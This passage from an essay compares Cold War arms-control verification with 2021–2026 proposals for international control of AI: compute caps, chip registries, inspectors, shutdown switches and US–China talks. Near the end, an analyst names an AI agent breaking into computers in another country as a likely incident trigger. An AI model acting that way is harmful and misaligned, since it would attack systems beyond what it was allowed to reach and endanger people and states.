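Coe and Vaynman make their argument with a mathematical model of two states, A and B. A monitors B, which could arm in secret. In each short period, B can spend resources trying to develop new arms, with a small chance of success. To persuade B not to try, A offers it a better settlement of their disputes. If A catches B trying, or B succeeds and reveals its new arms, A withdraws the offer and the two return to an arms race or war.

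A deal without inspectors can work only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG

where:

- δ is how much a state values the next period compared with the present one;
- λ is the chance that one period's effort gives B the new arms;
- τ is the chance that A detects an effort that has not succeeded;
- S is the surplus, the total that both sides save by avoiding an arms race or war;
- k is what one period's effort costs B;
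- G is how much better off B would be if it became armed than if A caught and punished it.

The right side is what B can expect to gain by cheating for one period. The left side is the largest reward A can offer, multiplied by the chance that B loses it by cheating. B loses the reward if its effort to arm succeeds, because the new arms become known, or if the effort fails and A detects it.

Suppose the disputed issues are worth 1 per period in total and δ is 0.95, so their value over all future periods is 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20. Without a deal, A can expect 15 and B 3, and they waste the other 2 on an arms race, so S is 2. B would have 8 if it became armed, so G is 5. If λ is 0.1 and k is 0.02, the right side is 0.455 and the left side is 0.19 + 1.71τ. The deal works if τ is at least about 0.155.

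A detection chance of 15.5 per cent per period is enough to deter B, even though a state that kept cheating would have about a 42 per cent chance of arming before A caught it. B gets up to 2 from the deal, so it would gain only 3 more by arming and would lose the 2 if caught. The table shows how the required chance changes with the other values held constant.

| Change to the example | Detection chance needed per period |
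|---|---|
| None | 0.155 |
| Arming is half as valuable (G = 2.5) | 0.02 |
| An arms race is twice as wasteful (S = 4) | 0.02 |
| Arming is twice as likely to succeed (λ = 0.2) | 0.36 |
| Arming is twice as valuable (G = 10) | 0.43 |
| Arming is twice as likely to succeed and twice as valuable | 0.99 |

Abolition makes G large because hidden bombs are worth most when nobody else has any. Coe and Vaynman therefore expect that a technically advanced state would need less monitoring under a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons than under one of zero.

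In the example, only one side can arm. In their online appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that can both cheat, so both must be rewarded from the surplus for complying. If both have B's values and the surplus is still 2, each must have a 42 per cent chance of detecting the other's cheating. The required chance falls back to 15.5 per cent only if the surplus doubles.

### What inspectors give away

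If a state cannot monitor its rival closely enough from outside, the rival can admit inspectors. In Coe and Vaynman's model, fear of cheating alone could not prevent a deal if these inspectors learned only whether the rival was arming. However tempting it was to cheat, enough inspectors could make detection almost certain, and both sides would save the cost of an arms race.

Real inspectors also learn things that would help A in a war. The deal therefore has to meet a second condition:

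1 + δW − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Here W is what A could expect from attacking B, or from an arms race against it, while A has the benefit of inspection. N is B's value once armed (8 in the example), and V is B's value without a deal (3). A could break the deal by exploiting what its inspectors have learned, and B could break it by expelling them and starting to arm. The deal must offer each side at least as much as it could get by breaking it, and only 20 is available in total, so W can be at most about 16.5. A expected 15 before it had inspectors, so the deal becomes impossible if inspection improves A's prospects by more than about a tenth.

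Inspection can do damage well before it reaches this limit. Suppose what the inspectors reveal raises A's prospects in a conflict from 15 to 16 and lowers B's from 3 to 2.5. The surplus shrinks to 1.5 and G grows to 5.5, so the detection chance A needs rises from 15.5 to 28 per cent to offset this.

How much an inspection reveals depends partly on what else is nearby. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material with a ban on turning it into warheads. Inspectors could check the production ban at a few large plants. But a state could assemble warheads at almost any military base, so to check the warhead ban, inspectors would have to enter many bases, where they would see much else. Inspection also reveals more about a closed state than an open one, whose newspapers have already published much of what inspectors would find.

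In the model, arming is always a cost to a government, so there is little room for a government that simply prefers to arm. Coe and Vaynman reply that even leaders who want nuclear superiority should want it as cheaply as possible. This is persuasive if the leaders want to preserve a fixed lead, but less so if they expect their lead to grow. In the model, A can also compensate B by conceding on their disputes, whereas American governments in these years were seldom willing to make concessions on, say, Germany in exchange for inspection.

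### Warships, reactors and Antarctica

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships but not their armies or air forces. The treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 limited the size, guns and total tonnage of large warships but did not provide for inspectors. According to Coe and Vaynman, governments did not think they needed any, because a battleship took years to build and spies or newspapers would notice it. The British Admiralty saw "no real doubt as to the facts in such matters".

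Aircraft and armies were much harder to watch from outside. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could quickly call up trained men. Allied inspectors had checked both in Germany after 1919, so inspection was possible, but Britain would not accept it at home because some of its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. Ministers feared that France would see the "bareness of the cupboard" and stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. American officials feared that the Japanese would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

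The Washington treaty is evidence against the view that unequal positions prevent agreement, because it allowed the United States ten tons of battleships for every six of Japan's. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) explains that the Americans in return agreed not to fortify their bases in the western Pacific, which gave Japan the advantage close to home. The two countries could agree without being equal because each could gain something different. But Germany and Japan both cheated on naval limits, and the treaties had collapsed by the later 1930s.

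The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, took on a small part of the work Baruch had planned for his Authority. Eisenhower had proposed the agency to the UN General Assembly in December 1953, in a speech intended partly to impress world opinion. The Soviet Union first demanded a ban on using nuclear weapons but agreed in 1955 to negotiate without one. The agency helped countries obtain nuclear material and equipment for civilian use. Its inspectors checked that countries did not divert this help to military purposes, but they had no right to enter American or Soviet weapons plants.

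Neither great power had to reveal secrets or give up weapons to join, so the agency avoided both the staging problem and the trade-off between transparency and security. For the same reason, the agency is weak evidence about what rivals would accept from each other. It is better evidence against Spanier and Nogee's argument, because a proposal with an obvious propaganda purpose led to a working institution.

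Twelve governments, including the American and the Soviet, signed the Antarctic Treaty on 1 December 1959, less than three months after Khrushchev had proposed to abolish all armies. The treaty lets each of them send observers to any part of Antarctica at any time and photograph it from the air. The Soviet Union had rejected much weaker inspection at home, so its leaders evidently did not object to inspection everywhere. As Coe and Vaynman point out, inspections outside Soviet territory did not threaten other Soviet military secrets. But nobody had much reason to put weapons in Antarctica, so the treaty is equally consistent with the explanation that governments preferred to arm and the explanation that inspection would have exposed too much.

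### Nuclear tests, 1958–1963

The Soviet Union announced on 31 March 1958 that it would stop nuclear tests, and asked the United States and Britain to do the same. It had just finished a test series, and an American series was about to begin. Eisenhower went ahead with the American tests, added more, and then agreed to a pause from 31 October. After two last Soviet tests in early November, both sides stopped for nearly three years while they negotiated a permanent ban.

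No inspectors checked the moratorium. According to McDonnell, American scientists first believed that seismometers could reliably detect underground explosions with few or no visits to the site. But in January 1959 new test data suggested that the smallest explosion seismometers could reliably identify was about 20 kilotons, rather than 5 as previously thought, so a test the size of the Hiroshima bomb, about 15 kilotons, might go unidentified. The United States therefore wanted many more detection stations and inspections on Soviet soil. Soviet negotiators wanted each inspection to be voluntary, because inspectors could gather military information unrelated to tests.

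This dispute over underground tests fits Coe and Vaynman's argument well, but the end of the moratorium does not. American intelligence reported in April 1961 that the Soviet Union had probably not been testing in secret, because exposure would be too embarrassing. That August, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet government publicly announced that it would resume testing. It had decided that it wanted to test, and neither cheating nor a threat to its secrets from inspectors was involved.

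Some American opposition to a test halt also had little to do with inspection. In March 1958 Donald Quarles, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, circulated a memorandum arguing that a halt would force the United States to limit its research and abandon some weapons programmes, and opposing any halt outside a wider, verified agreement. James Killian, the president's science adviser, disagreed about who would gain. He thought a pause would help the United States because it was ahead.

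By 1963 the dispute over underground tests was largely about the number of on-site inspections. Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington asked for seven, according to Daley (2026) in *Proving the Negative*. Daley writes that each number reflected a political judgement about how much uncertainty was acceptable, and that neither came from seismology.

A simple calculation supports him. Suppose seismometers record 50 tremors a year that nobody can identify, five of which are secret tests, and that inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test. Three inspections would have a 28 per cent chance of catching at least one test, and seven would have a 55 per cent chance. In practice inspectors would choose the most suspicious tremors and do better. But whether 28 or 55 per cent is enough depends on how much damage five secret tests could do, which people would judge differently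 depending on what they feared from the Soviet Union.

Opponents of a ban could also always demand more certainty. Scientists had found that a bomb set off in a large underground cavity would send out a weaker signal, but nobody knew how easily a state could dig such a cavity and hide the work. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, describes how critics assumed that this would be easy, while supporters emphasised the difficulty and the consequences of getting caught.

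In July 1963, negotiators in Moscow finally left underground tests out of the proposed ban and agreed on the rest in ten days. The agreement required no inspectors because each side could detect atmospheric tests with its own instruments. But Eisenhower had already proposed a ban on atmospheric tests alone in April 1959, and Khrushchev had called it "deceptive to the world". That ban would not have required inspectors on Soviet soil either, so the dispute over inspection cannot explain the four-year delay.

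The treaty also fits poorly with Spanier and Nogee's argument. In June 1961 Secretary of State Dean Rusk suggested proposing a ban on atmospheric and underwater tests, partly because a refusal would put the Soviet Union in the wrong. The Soviet Union accepted a ban on both when it signed the treaty in 1963.

The change was probably in what the two governments wanted. By 1963 both had completed large new series of tests and could continue testing underground. They had also come close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962. Weisiger argues that only this crisis made the danger of nuclear war seem real enough to motivate arms control.

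### Satellites and SALT I

In August 1960, less than four months after the Soviet Union shot down Powers's U-2, the United States recovered its first satellite photographs of Soviet territory. They covered more of the country than all the U-2 flights combined. Satellites could return regularly without risking a pilot. The Soviet Union protested at first but came to accept them, partly because it was launching its own.

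Coe and Vaynman use two American proposals to show what this changed. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers, which would have needed extensive on-site inspection that neither government really wanted. It dropped its demand for inspectors in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which opened in 1969. The talks produced two agreements in May 1972, together known as SALT I. One limited missile launchers and the other anti-ballistic missile (ABM) defences, which are meant to shoot down incoming missiles.

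The two sides chose what to limit in SALT I partly based on what satellites could photograph. A satellite can photograph a missile silo or a submarine under construction, but not a spare missile in a warehouse, so the agreement limited silos and submarine launch tubes instead of missiles. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide weapons from them, which made unilateral monitoring part of the agreement.

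Both satellite pictures and the missile balance changed between 1964 and 1972. The United States already had satellites in 1964, though their pictures later improved. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union built missiles quickly. A freeze in 1964 would have left it far behind, as Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in a footnote, but by 1972 it had more land-based intercontinental missile launchers than the United States. This fits the unequal-positions explanation. Satellites allowed the United States to do without inspectors, and near-equality gave Moscow a reason to accept limits, so SALT I may well have needed both.

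Maurer's account of the ABM treaty shows that a government can sign an agreement even when some of its leading officials would rather arm. Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American electronics would produce much better defences than the Soviet Union could build. They supported strict limits only after the vice-president had to break a 50–50 tie in the Senate to approve the first stage of the American system. They feared that the Soviet Union would build defences Congress would not let them match. When Congress later seemed willing to pay for more, they pressed for four American sites to one Soviet site, but President Nixon settled for two each.

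SALT I did not stop the competition, because it did not limit warheads and both sides could put several on each missile. Paul Nitze, one of the American negotiators, later argued that the agreement had made the arms race appear to slow without stopping the Soviet build-up, according to *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter of *America's Cold Warrior*.

### The INF Treaty

In November 1981 President Ronald Reagan offered to cancel a planned deployment of American missiles in western Europe if the Soviet Union dismantled its own intermediate-range missiles, including the new SS-20. The Soviet Union would have given up existing missiles in exchange for the cancellation of American ones that were not yet in place. Time wrote in 1983 that "there was no way" Moscow would agree. The Soviet leader Yuri Andropov rejected the offer, saying, "We are not naive people."

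In December 1987 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The treaty is probably the hardest case for Spanier and Nogee to explain, because an offer that looked certain to fail was accepted on much the same terms. It is also hard to explain by unequal positions, since the side with more missiles gave up more. By then, however, the United States had deployed its missiles in Europe, so Moscow got real reductions in return.

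Satellites could not verify this treaty because the missiles moved on trucks and could travel at night. The United States at first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". Critics called this the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors visit a breakfast-cereal factory. When agreement became likely, American officials worried about Soviet inspectors in US weapons plants, and the CIA recommended no on-site inspections.

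American engineers then found a way for inspections to reveal less. One Soviet factory made the SS-25, which the treaty allowed, and its first stage was identical to that of the banned SS-20. The second stages had different dimensions, so inspectors at the factory gate X-rayed that part of each missile without opening its container. Inspectors stayed permanently at one production site in each country and visited other declared sites to count missiles and watch their destruction.

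The trade-off explains these limits well, but it explains the change in Moscow less well. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev objected that inspectors in Europe would "see all that shame", meaning the poor state of Soviet divisions there. The political leaders overruled him. The divisions were as weak as before, but Gorbachev and his colleagues no longer thought that revealing this weakness would endanger the country. The severity of the trade-off therefore depends on what leaders fear as well as what inspectors can see. This makes the theory harder to test, because one could call any successful inspection harmless after the fact. Coe and Vaynman partly avoid this problem by citing Soviet discussions from before the treaty.

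Like a comprehensive scheme, the INF Treaty abolished a whole category of missiles under inspection, but it left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of nuclear weapons on submarines, bombers and longer-range missiles. A few hidden SS-20s would have added little to the Soviet arsenal, so the inspectors did not have to find every one.

### Weighing the explanations

None of the four explanations fits every case.

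| Agreement | Main means of monitoring | Hardest to reconcile with |
|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties, 1922 and 1930 | Spies and newspapers | Unequal positions |
| International Atomic Energy Agency, 1957 | Inspectors at assisted civilian sites | Proposals made to be refused |
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | Seismometers and air sampling | Inspection as the main obstacle, given how it ended |
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Observers with free access | Proposals made to be refused |
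| Test ban, 1963 | Each side's own instruments | Proposals made to be refused; inspection, given the four-year delay |
| SALT I, 1972 | Satellites | A simple preference for arming |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Satellites and limited inspection | Proposals made to be refused; unequal positions |

Spanier and Nogee describe much of the bargaining accurately. In February 1959, a State Department official told colleagues that propaganda had "moved into the ascendency" in the test-ban talks. Washington also made insincere offers of inspection. But governments could later sign what they had first offered for show, so we can infer little from a propaganda motive about whether a proposal could succeed.

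Coe and Vaynman best explain which agreements were possible. Those that passed either used no inspectors or kept them away from important secrets. Negotiators of a partial measure can choose something they can monitor and leave out the rest, as they left out underground tests in 1963. A comprehensive scheme must also cover the activities that are hardest to monitor, and the linked Western package of 1957 had the same weakness.

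The trade-off does not explain every American refusal. The weak inspection terms offered in 1955 help explain why the United States withdrew its disarmament positions that September, but Stassen had already advised against seeking abolition. In 1946 the United States would not set a date for surrendering its bombs, even though doing so would have revealed no secrets. In these cases American leaders wanted to keep their weapons, at least for the time being. Similarly, some officials opposed a test moratorium because they wanted to continue testing.

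Coe and Vaynman suggest that American hawks and doves disagreed mainly about how likely and how dangerous Soviet cheating was, and that enough inspection would have satisfied both. Such inspection would not have satisfied Laird and Packard, who wanted to preserve the chance of an American lead in missile defence.

Unequal positions mattered most when the goal was to abolish a weapon completely. The naval powers could agree to fleets in a ratio of ten to six, but states abolishing a weapon can bargain only over the order in which they give it up, and a state whose security depends on that weapon has little reason to go first.

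### From disarmament to arms control

By 1960 a group of mostly American scholars had begun to question whether disarmament was the right goal. The journal *Daedalus* devoted its autumn issue that year to arms control. The *Editor's Prefatory Note* (1960) recalled that most people had until recently regarded war as inevitable. Two influential books followed in 1961, *Strategy and Arms Control* by Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, and *The Control of the Arms Race* by the Australian scholar Hedley Bull.

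Schelling and Halperin defined arms control as "all the forms of military cooperation between potential enemies" that make war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for (McDonnell quotes the full definition). The two sides could cooperate without reducing the number of weapons, for example by setting up a hotline, promising not to test, or reaching an unspoken understanding that neither would build a certain weapon if the other did not. Daley notes that Schelling and Halperin treated arms control as an extension of military strategy. They assumed that the two sides would remain enemies with nuclear weapons, and asked how to keep them from using those weapons.

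The main concern was what each side could gain by striking first. Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, in separate silos, and each missile has a 70 per cent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. If one country fires them all, about 300 of the other's missiles survive to retaliate. If the attacker has hidden 50 extra missiles, about 290 survive. Now suppose a treaty has reduced both countries to 20 missiles. The same attack leaves about six, and an attacker with 50 hidden missiles would probably leave none. In this example, deep cuts make both a surprise attack and a small amount of cheating far more dangerous.

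Submarines and mobile missiles can change these numbers because an attacker cannot easily find them. Supporters of arms control therefore wanted to protect such weapons and restrict those that threatened them. According to Maurer, they considered large, accurate land-based missiles dangerous because these could destroy the other side's forces in a first strike. They also opposed missile defences, contrary to the usual idea that defensive weapons are harmless, because a country that expected to shoot down the few enemy missiles that survived its attack might be more willing to launch one.

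Monitoring became easier in one respect, because inspectors only had to notice changes large enough to threaten either side's ability to retaliate, rather than find every bomb. But some weapons, such as missile submarines, now had to stay hidden even from inspectors.

Bull argued that states arm because they are in conflict, so an agreement on weapons cannot by itself remove the reasons for war. He also doubted that states could ever fully disarm, because they would keep the knowledge and industry to make weapons again. He judged an arms agreement by whether it made states more secure, and saw no value in reducing weapons for its own sake.

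Some supporters of disarmament criticised these ideas, arguing that deterrence might fail one day and that a stable balance would still leave enough nuclear weapons to destroy both countries. Other critics doubted that governments could agree on which weapons were stabilising. Maurer shows that American officials often privately judged proposals by how much they would help the United States against the Soviet Union. In his account, the ABM treaty succeeded partly because some officials saw it as a permanent limit on a dangerous weapon, while others saw it as a way to hold the Soviet Union back until Congress would pay for more missile defences.

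Governments formally kept the goal of comprehensive disarmament. In September 1961 Congress created an Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and the next year the United States and the Soviet Union submitted plans for general and complete disarmament to a new committee in Geneva. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 still commits its members to negotiate on a treaty for general and complete disarmament, but sets no deadline for concluding one.

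## Proposals for comprehensive international control of AI, 2021–2026

In 2021 Zaidi and Dafoe studied the Baruch Plan for lessons about controlling powerful technology. Since then, private organisations have proposed comprehensive schemes for AI that resemble the plan. Most of them concern superintelligence, AI that greatly outperforms people at every intellectual task. Their supporters want either to stop companies and governments from building it or to let only an international body do so.

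An early proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), is a draft treaty that would halt dangerous AI development worldwide by limiting compute, the processing power used to train or run an AI system. Later proposals are much more detailed.

### A campaign named after Baruch

The Trustless Computing Association's *Announcement of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan of AI*, published in July 2024, began the scheme that borrows most openly from the Baruch Plan of 1946, which the association named as its inspiration. The association wanted a coalition of non-governmental organisations, and later states, to establish a global federal organisation for AI. Under the related *Harnessing AI Risk Initiative*, the new organisation would also have its own advanced AI laboratory, much as the authority proposed in the Baruch Plan would have done its own atomic research.

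*Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* (Guerreschi, 2025) dates the coalition's formal launch to 18 December 2024. In a project summary, Guerreschi says he wants to avoid the failures of 1946 by negotiating in a more effective and inclusive way. The idea that the way of negotiating caused those failures is open to doubt, because Stalin would probably have refused any scheme that stopped him from building a bomb, however the talks were organised.

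The campaign has since narrowed its approach to seeking a treaty led by the United States and China, and it regards President Donald Trump as the main obstacle. The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI is trying to persuade about a dozen people who could influence him, and holds private consultations in Washington on what such a treaty would look like. The Coalition remains small, with ten member organisations and more than forty advisers by Guerreschi's count, and reports having received $70,000 in total.

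### The MIRI draft and its limits on training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, has drafted an agreement in much more detail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the draft articles, with notes on each. MIRI argues in its *Summary* (2026) that the ban is needed because catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Many experts put the risk of human extinction from AI nearer 10 per cent, but Scher and colleagues argue that even this would justify a halt.

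The proposal defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can tell before training whether a system will have that ability, so the agreement would treat any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. The American consultants of 1946 proposed a similar rule, under which any uranium mine outside the Authority's control would be a violation, whatever its owner intended.

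The limits are in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual steps of arithmetic a computer performs.

| Training | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers report it in advance, get approval and use only listed techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from specific exceptions such as medical technology |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

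Some companies had already trained models above the ceiling. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models exceeded 10²⁴. Governments could not recall models that anyone can download, so people could keep using them, but nobody could lawfully retrain them on a large scale.

### Registering and watching the chips

To enforce these limits, inspectors would need to know where the chips are. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the ceiling of 10²⁴. At the same efficiency, a data centre with 100,000 of them would reach the ceiling in under three hours.

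The agreement would therefore cover every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Within 120 days of its entry into force, each state would have to:

- find these clusters and bring them into declared facilities;
- give a new international office, the Coalition Technical Body, a register of their location, type and number, with serial numbers where available;
- update the register at least every 90 days from then on.

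States would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips and wait for approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until the Technical Body certified its destruction. Private companies could keep their chips and large data centres, but owners of small clusters might have to move them into a monitored centre and use them remotely.

Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Scher and colleagues argue that this is feasible because so few firms make the chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. The agreement would also allow a cap on annual chip production, so that no state could build up a large stock and then withdraw.

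Finding chips that companies have already sold is harder. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 chips would be easy to find, and one with 10,000 probably would be too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The limit of 16 chips is therefore well below the cluster size they are confident of finding.

Inspectors would stay at the declared facilities, at least at first. They could install tamper-proof cameras, measure electricity use and heat, and rerun some of the declared computations to see whether the results match. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could also require slower cables. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

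Training runs using between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so either country could block such a run anywhere in the agreement's territory. The developer would have to show the Technical Body all its code and data, though inspectors could not take data away.

Scher and colleagues concede that verification could leak sensitive information, the same trade-off between transparency and security that arose over Open Skies. They propose more automated checks and fewer foreign inspectors at military and intelligence data centres, but acknowledge that different rules for different sites might look unfair.

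### Limits on research

A ceiling on compute would not limit AI's abilities for long by itself, because researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train AI. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a level that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to reach today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and a developer could do that much computation in a week with 16 unregistered chips.

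The draft therefore restricts research on better general-purpose training methods, on training across scattered sites, and on faster or more efficient AI chips. The Technical Body would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Researchers could still develop AI for specific uses, such as diagnosing disease, if the work did not advance general abilities.

Each state would need an agency to keep in touch with researchers and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview scientists, monitor where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. In 1946 Lilienthal's consultants had listed the need to keep track of scientists as one of the drawbacks of a system based on inspection.

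### Enforcement and states that stay out

An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. It would act only by consensus, and each member could veto the Technical Body's decisions. The body's director could tighten or change some limits in an emergency, but only for thirty days without the council's approval. Baruch had tried to remove the great powers' veto over punishment. Scher and colleagues instead make a veto central to their scheme because they think neither country would join without a decisive say.

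The veto would matter less for punishment, since the two countries would also verify and enforce the agreement separately. Their first response to a violation would be diplomatic pressure and sanctions. If these failed, they could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. Keeping chips in known places would make it easier to disable them if a state persisted. This approach to enforcement is close to Acheson's view in 1946 that states would decide for themselves how to respond to a serious violation, whatever the voting rules.

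States outside the agreement would face much the same pressure. Scher and colleagues justify this pressure by arguing that a superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone. They estimate that if only the United States halted, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that if both countries halted, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to outsiders. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member states, although members could end that too.

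States could reach this agreement in steps, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The halt might then last decades, until researchers had shown over several years that they could control such systems. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that governments lacked the political will for the agreement, and they kept that judgement when the draft appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026.

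### An international body that builds advanced AI

In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the research organisation Forethought proposes that a group of governments jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and, eventually, superintelligence. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Forethought calls the note a work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

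Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" is modelled on Intelsat, an international organisation set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. Its nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, and four countries important to chip production (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The project would hire one or more companies to do the work and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Forethought accepts that this would speed up AI development, but thinks a project far ahead of its competitors could pause at dangerous moments without losing its lead.

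Members would need the project's approval and oversight to train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the MIRI ceiling.

Members would vote in proportion to their shares. The United States would hold 52 per cent and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing, and the project would sell the remaining 23 per cent to new members and companies. The United States could therefore decide most questions alone. On major ones, such as when to release a model, it would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Together, the nine founders would hold 67 per cent of the shares, just over two-thirds, but a somewhat larger part of the vote, because companies' shares would carry no votes.

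In 1946 Skobeltsyn expected the international Authority to be American in practice. Forethought's proposal would write an American majority into the treaty, on the grounds that the United States would not join without one. It adds physical safeguards against a takeover by the United States. Half the computing capacity would be outside the country, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. If the technology allowed it, the project would also encrypt each model and divide it among the nine founders, so that at least six would have to agree before anyone could use it.

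China could join, but not as a founder, because Forethought assumes the United States would not accept that. Countries that stayed out would receive a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that members would not use AI against their sovereignty. In return, they would have to stay below the training limit and not attack members. Any that broke these conditions would lose all AI-related trade.

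### The proposals beside the Baruch Plan

The table leaves out the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, which campaigns mainly for a way of negotiating.

| | Baruch Plan, 1946 | MIRI draft, 2025 | Intelsat for AGI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Atomic bombs, and dangerous atomic work outside the Authority's control | Superintelligence, training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and research that leads towards it | Training above 10²⁷ FLOP without the project's approval |
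| Owner of the dangerous activity | The international Authority owns or manages it | Nobody may carry it out; owners keep their chips under monitoring | The project, in which the United States has 52 per cent |
| Inspectors | The Authority's staff | The Technical Body, with American and Chinese inspectors | The project oversees large training runs by members |
| Order of steps | Controls first; the United States gives up its bombs once they work, with no date | Transparency measures, then the full agreement; chips registered within 120 days | Other democracies form a coalition and agree terms with the United States, then invite more countries |
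| Punishment | The Security Council, without a veto | Member states, through sanctions and then disruption | Members, by a two-thirds vote; offenders lose AI trade |

Forethought's project is closest to the Acheson–Lilienthal idea that one international body should do the dangerous work itself. On ownership, the MIRI draft is nearer to the Soviet control proposals of June 1947, which left atomic plants in national hands, subject to inspection. But the MIRI draft would keep inspectors in data centres continuously, which Gromyko rejected for atomic plants.

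The order of steps also differs from that proposed in 1946. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would stop large-scale training at the same time, and both could keep using their existing models. The United States would still sacrifice more, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, because it would give up its lead. Under Forethought's plan, the United States would keep its lead and gain legal protection for it.

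### Limited steps in 2026

Recent steps by companies and governments have been much more modest. An open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for companies to coordinate the pace of development, and for governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators without waiting for others. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

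Later that month Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Washington to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel to warn each other of serious incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The announcement gave no starting date for the channel. It also did not specify which incidents would count or what each side would disclose, as the Greek site InfoCom noted in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

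The channel resembles the hotlines that Schelling and Halperin counted as arms control, since it would help rivals manage a crisis without limiting what they build. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the analyst Paul Triolo explains that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. One likely trigger is an AI agent (a system that acts on its own) breaking into computers in the other country. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks the September agreement may already be close to the most the current relationship allows.

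The two governments planned to hold their next exchange by November. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue (HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026)). Trump and Xi discussed AI there on 19 November, but it is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue.

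The summit produced promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. The Chinese state news agency described Xi's position more generally, as keeping AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives both versions. Bessent's is more specific, but it comes from an interview, and neither version includes a way to check compliance.

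Competition over chips continued during these talks. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Both the MIRI draft and the Coalition's treaty would require him or a successor to reverse that position.

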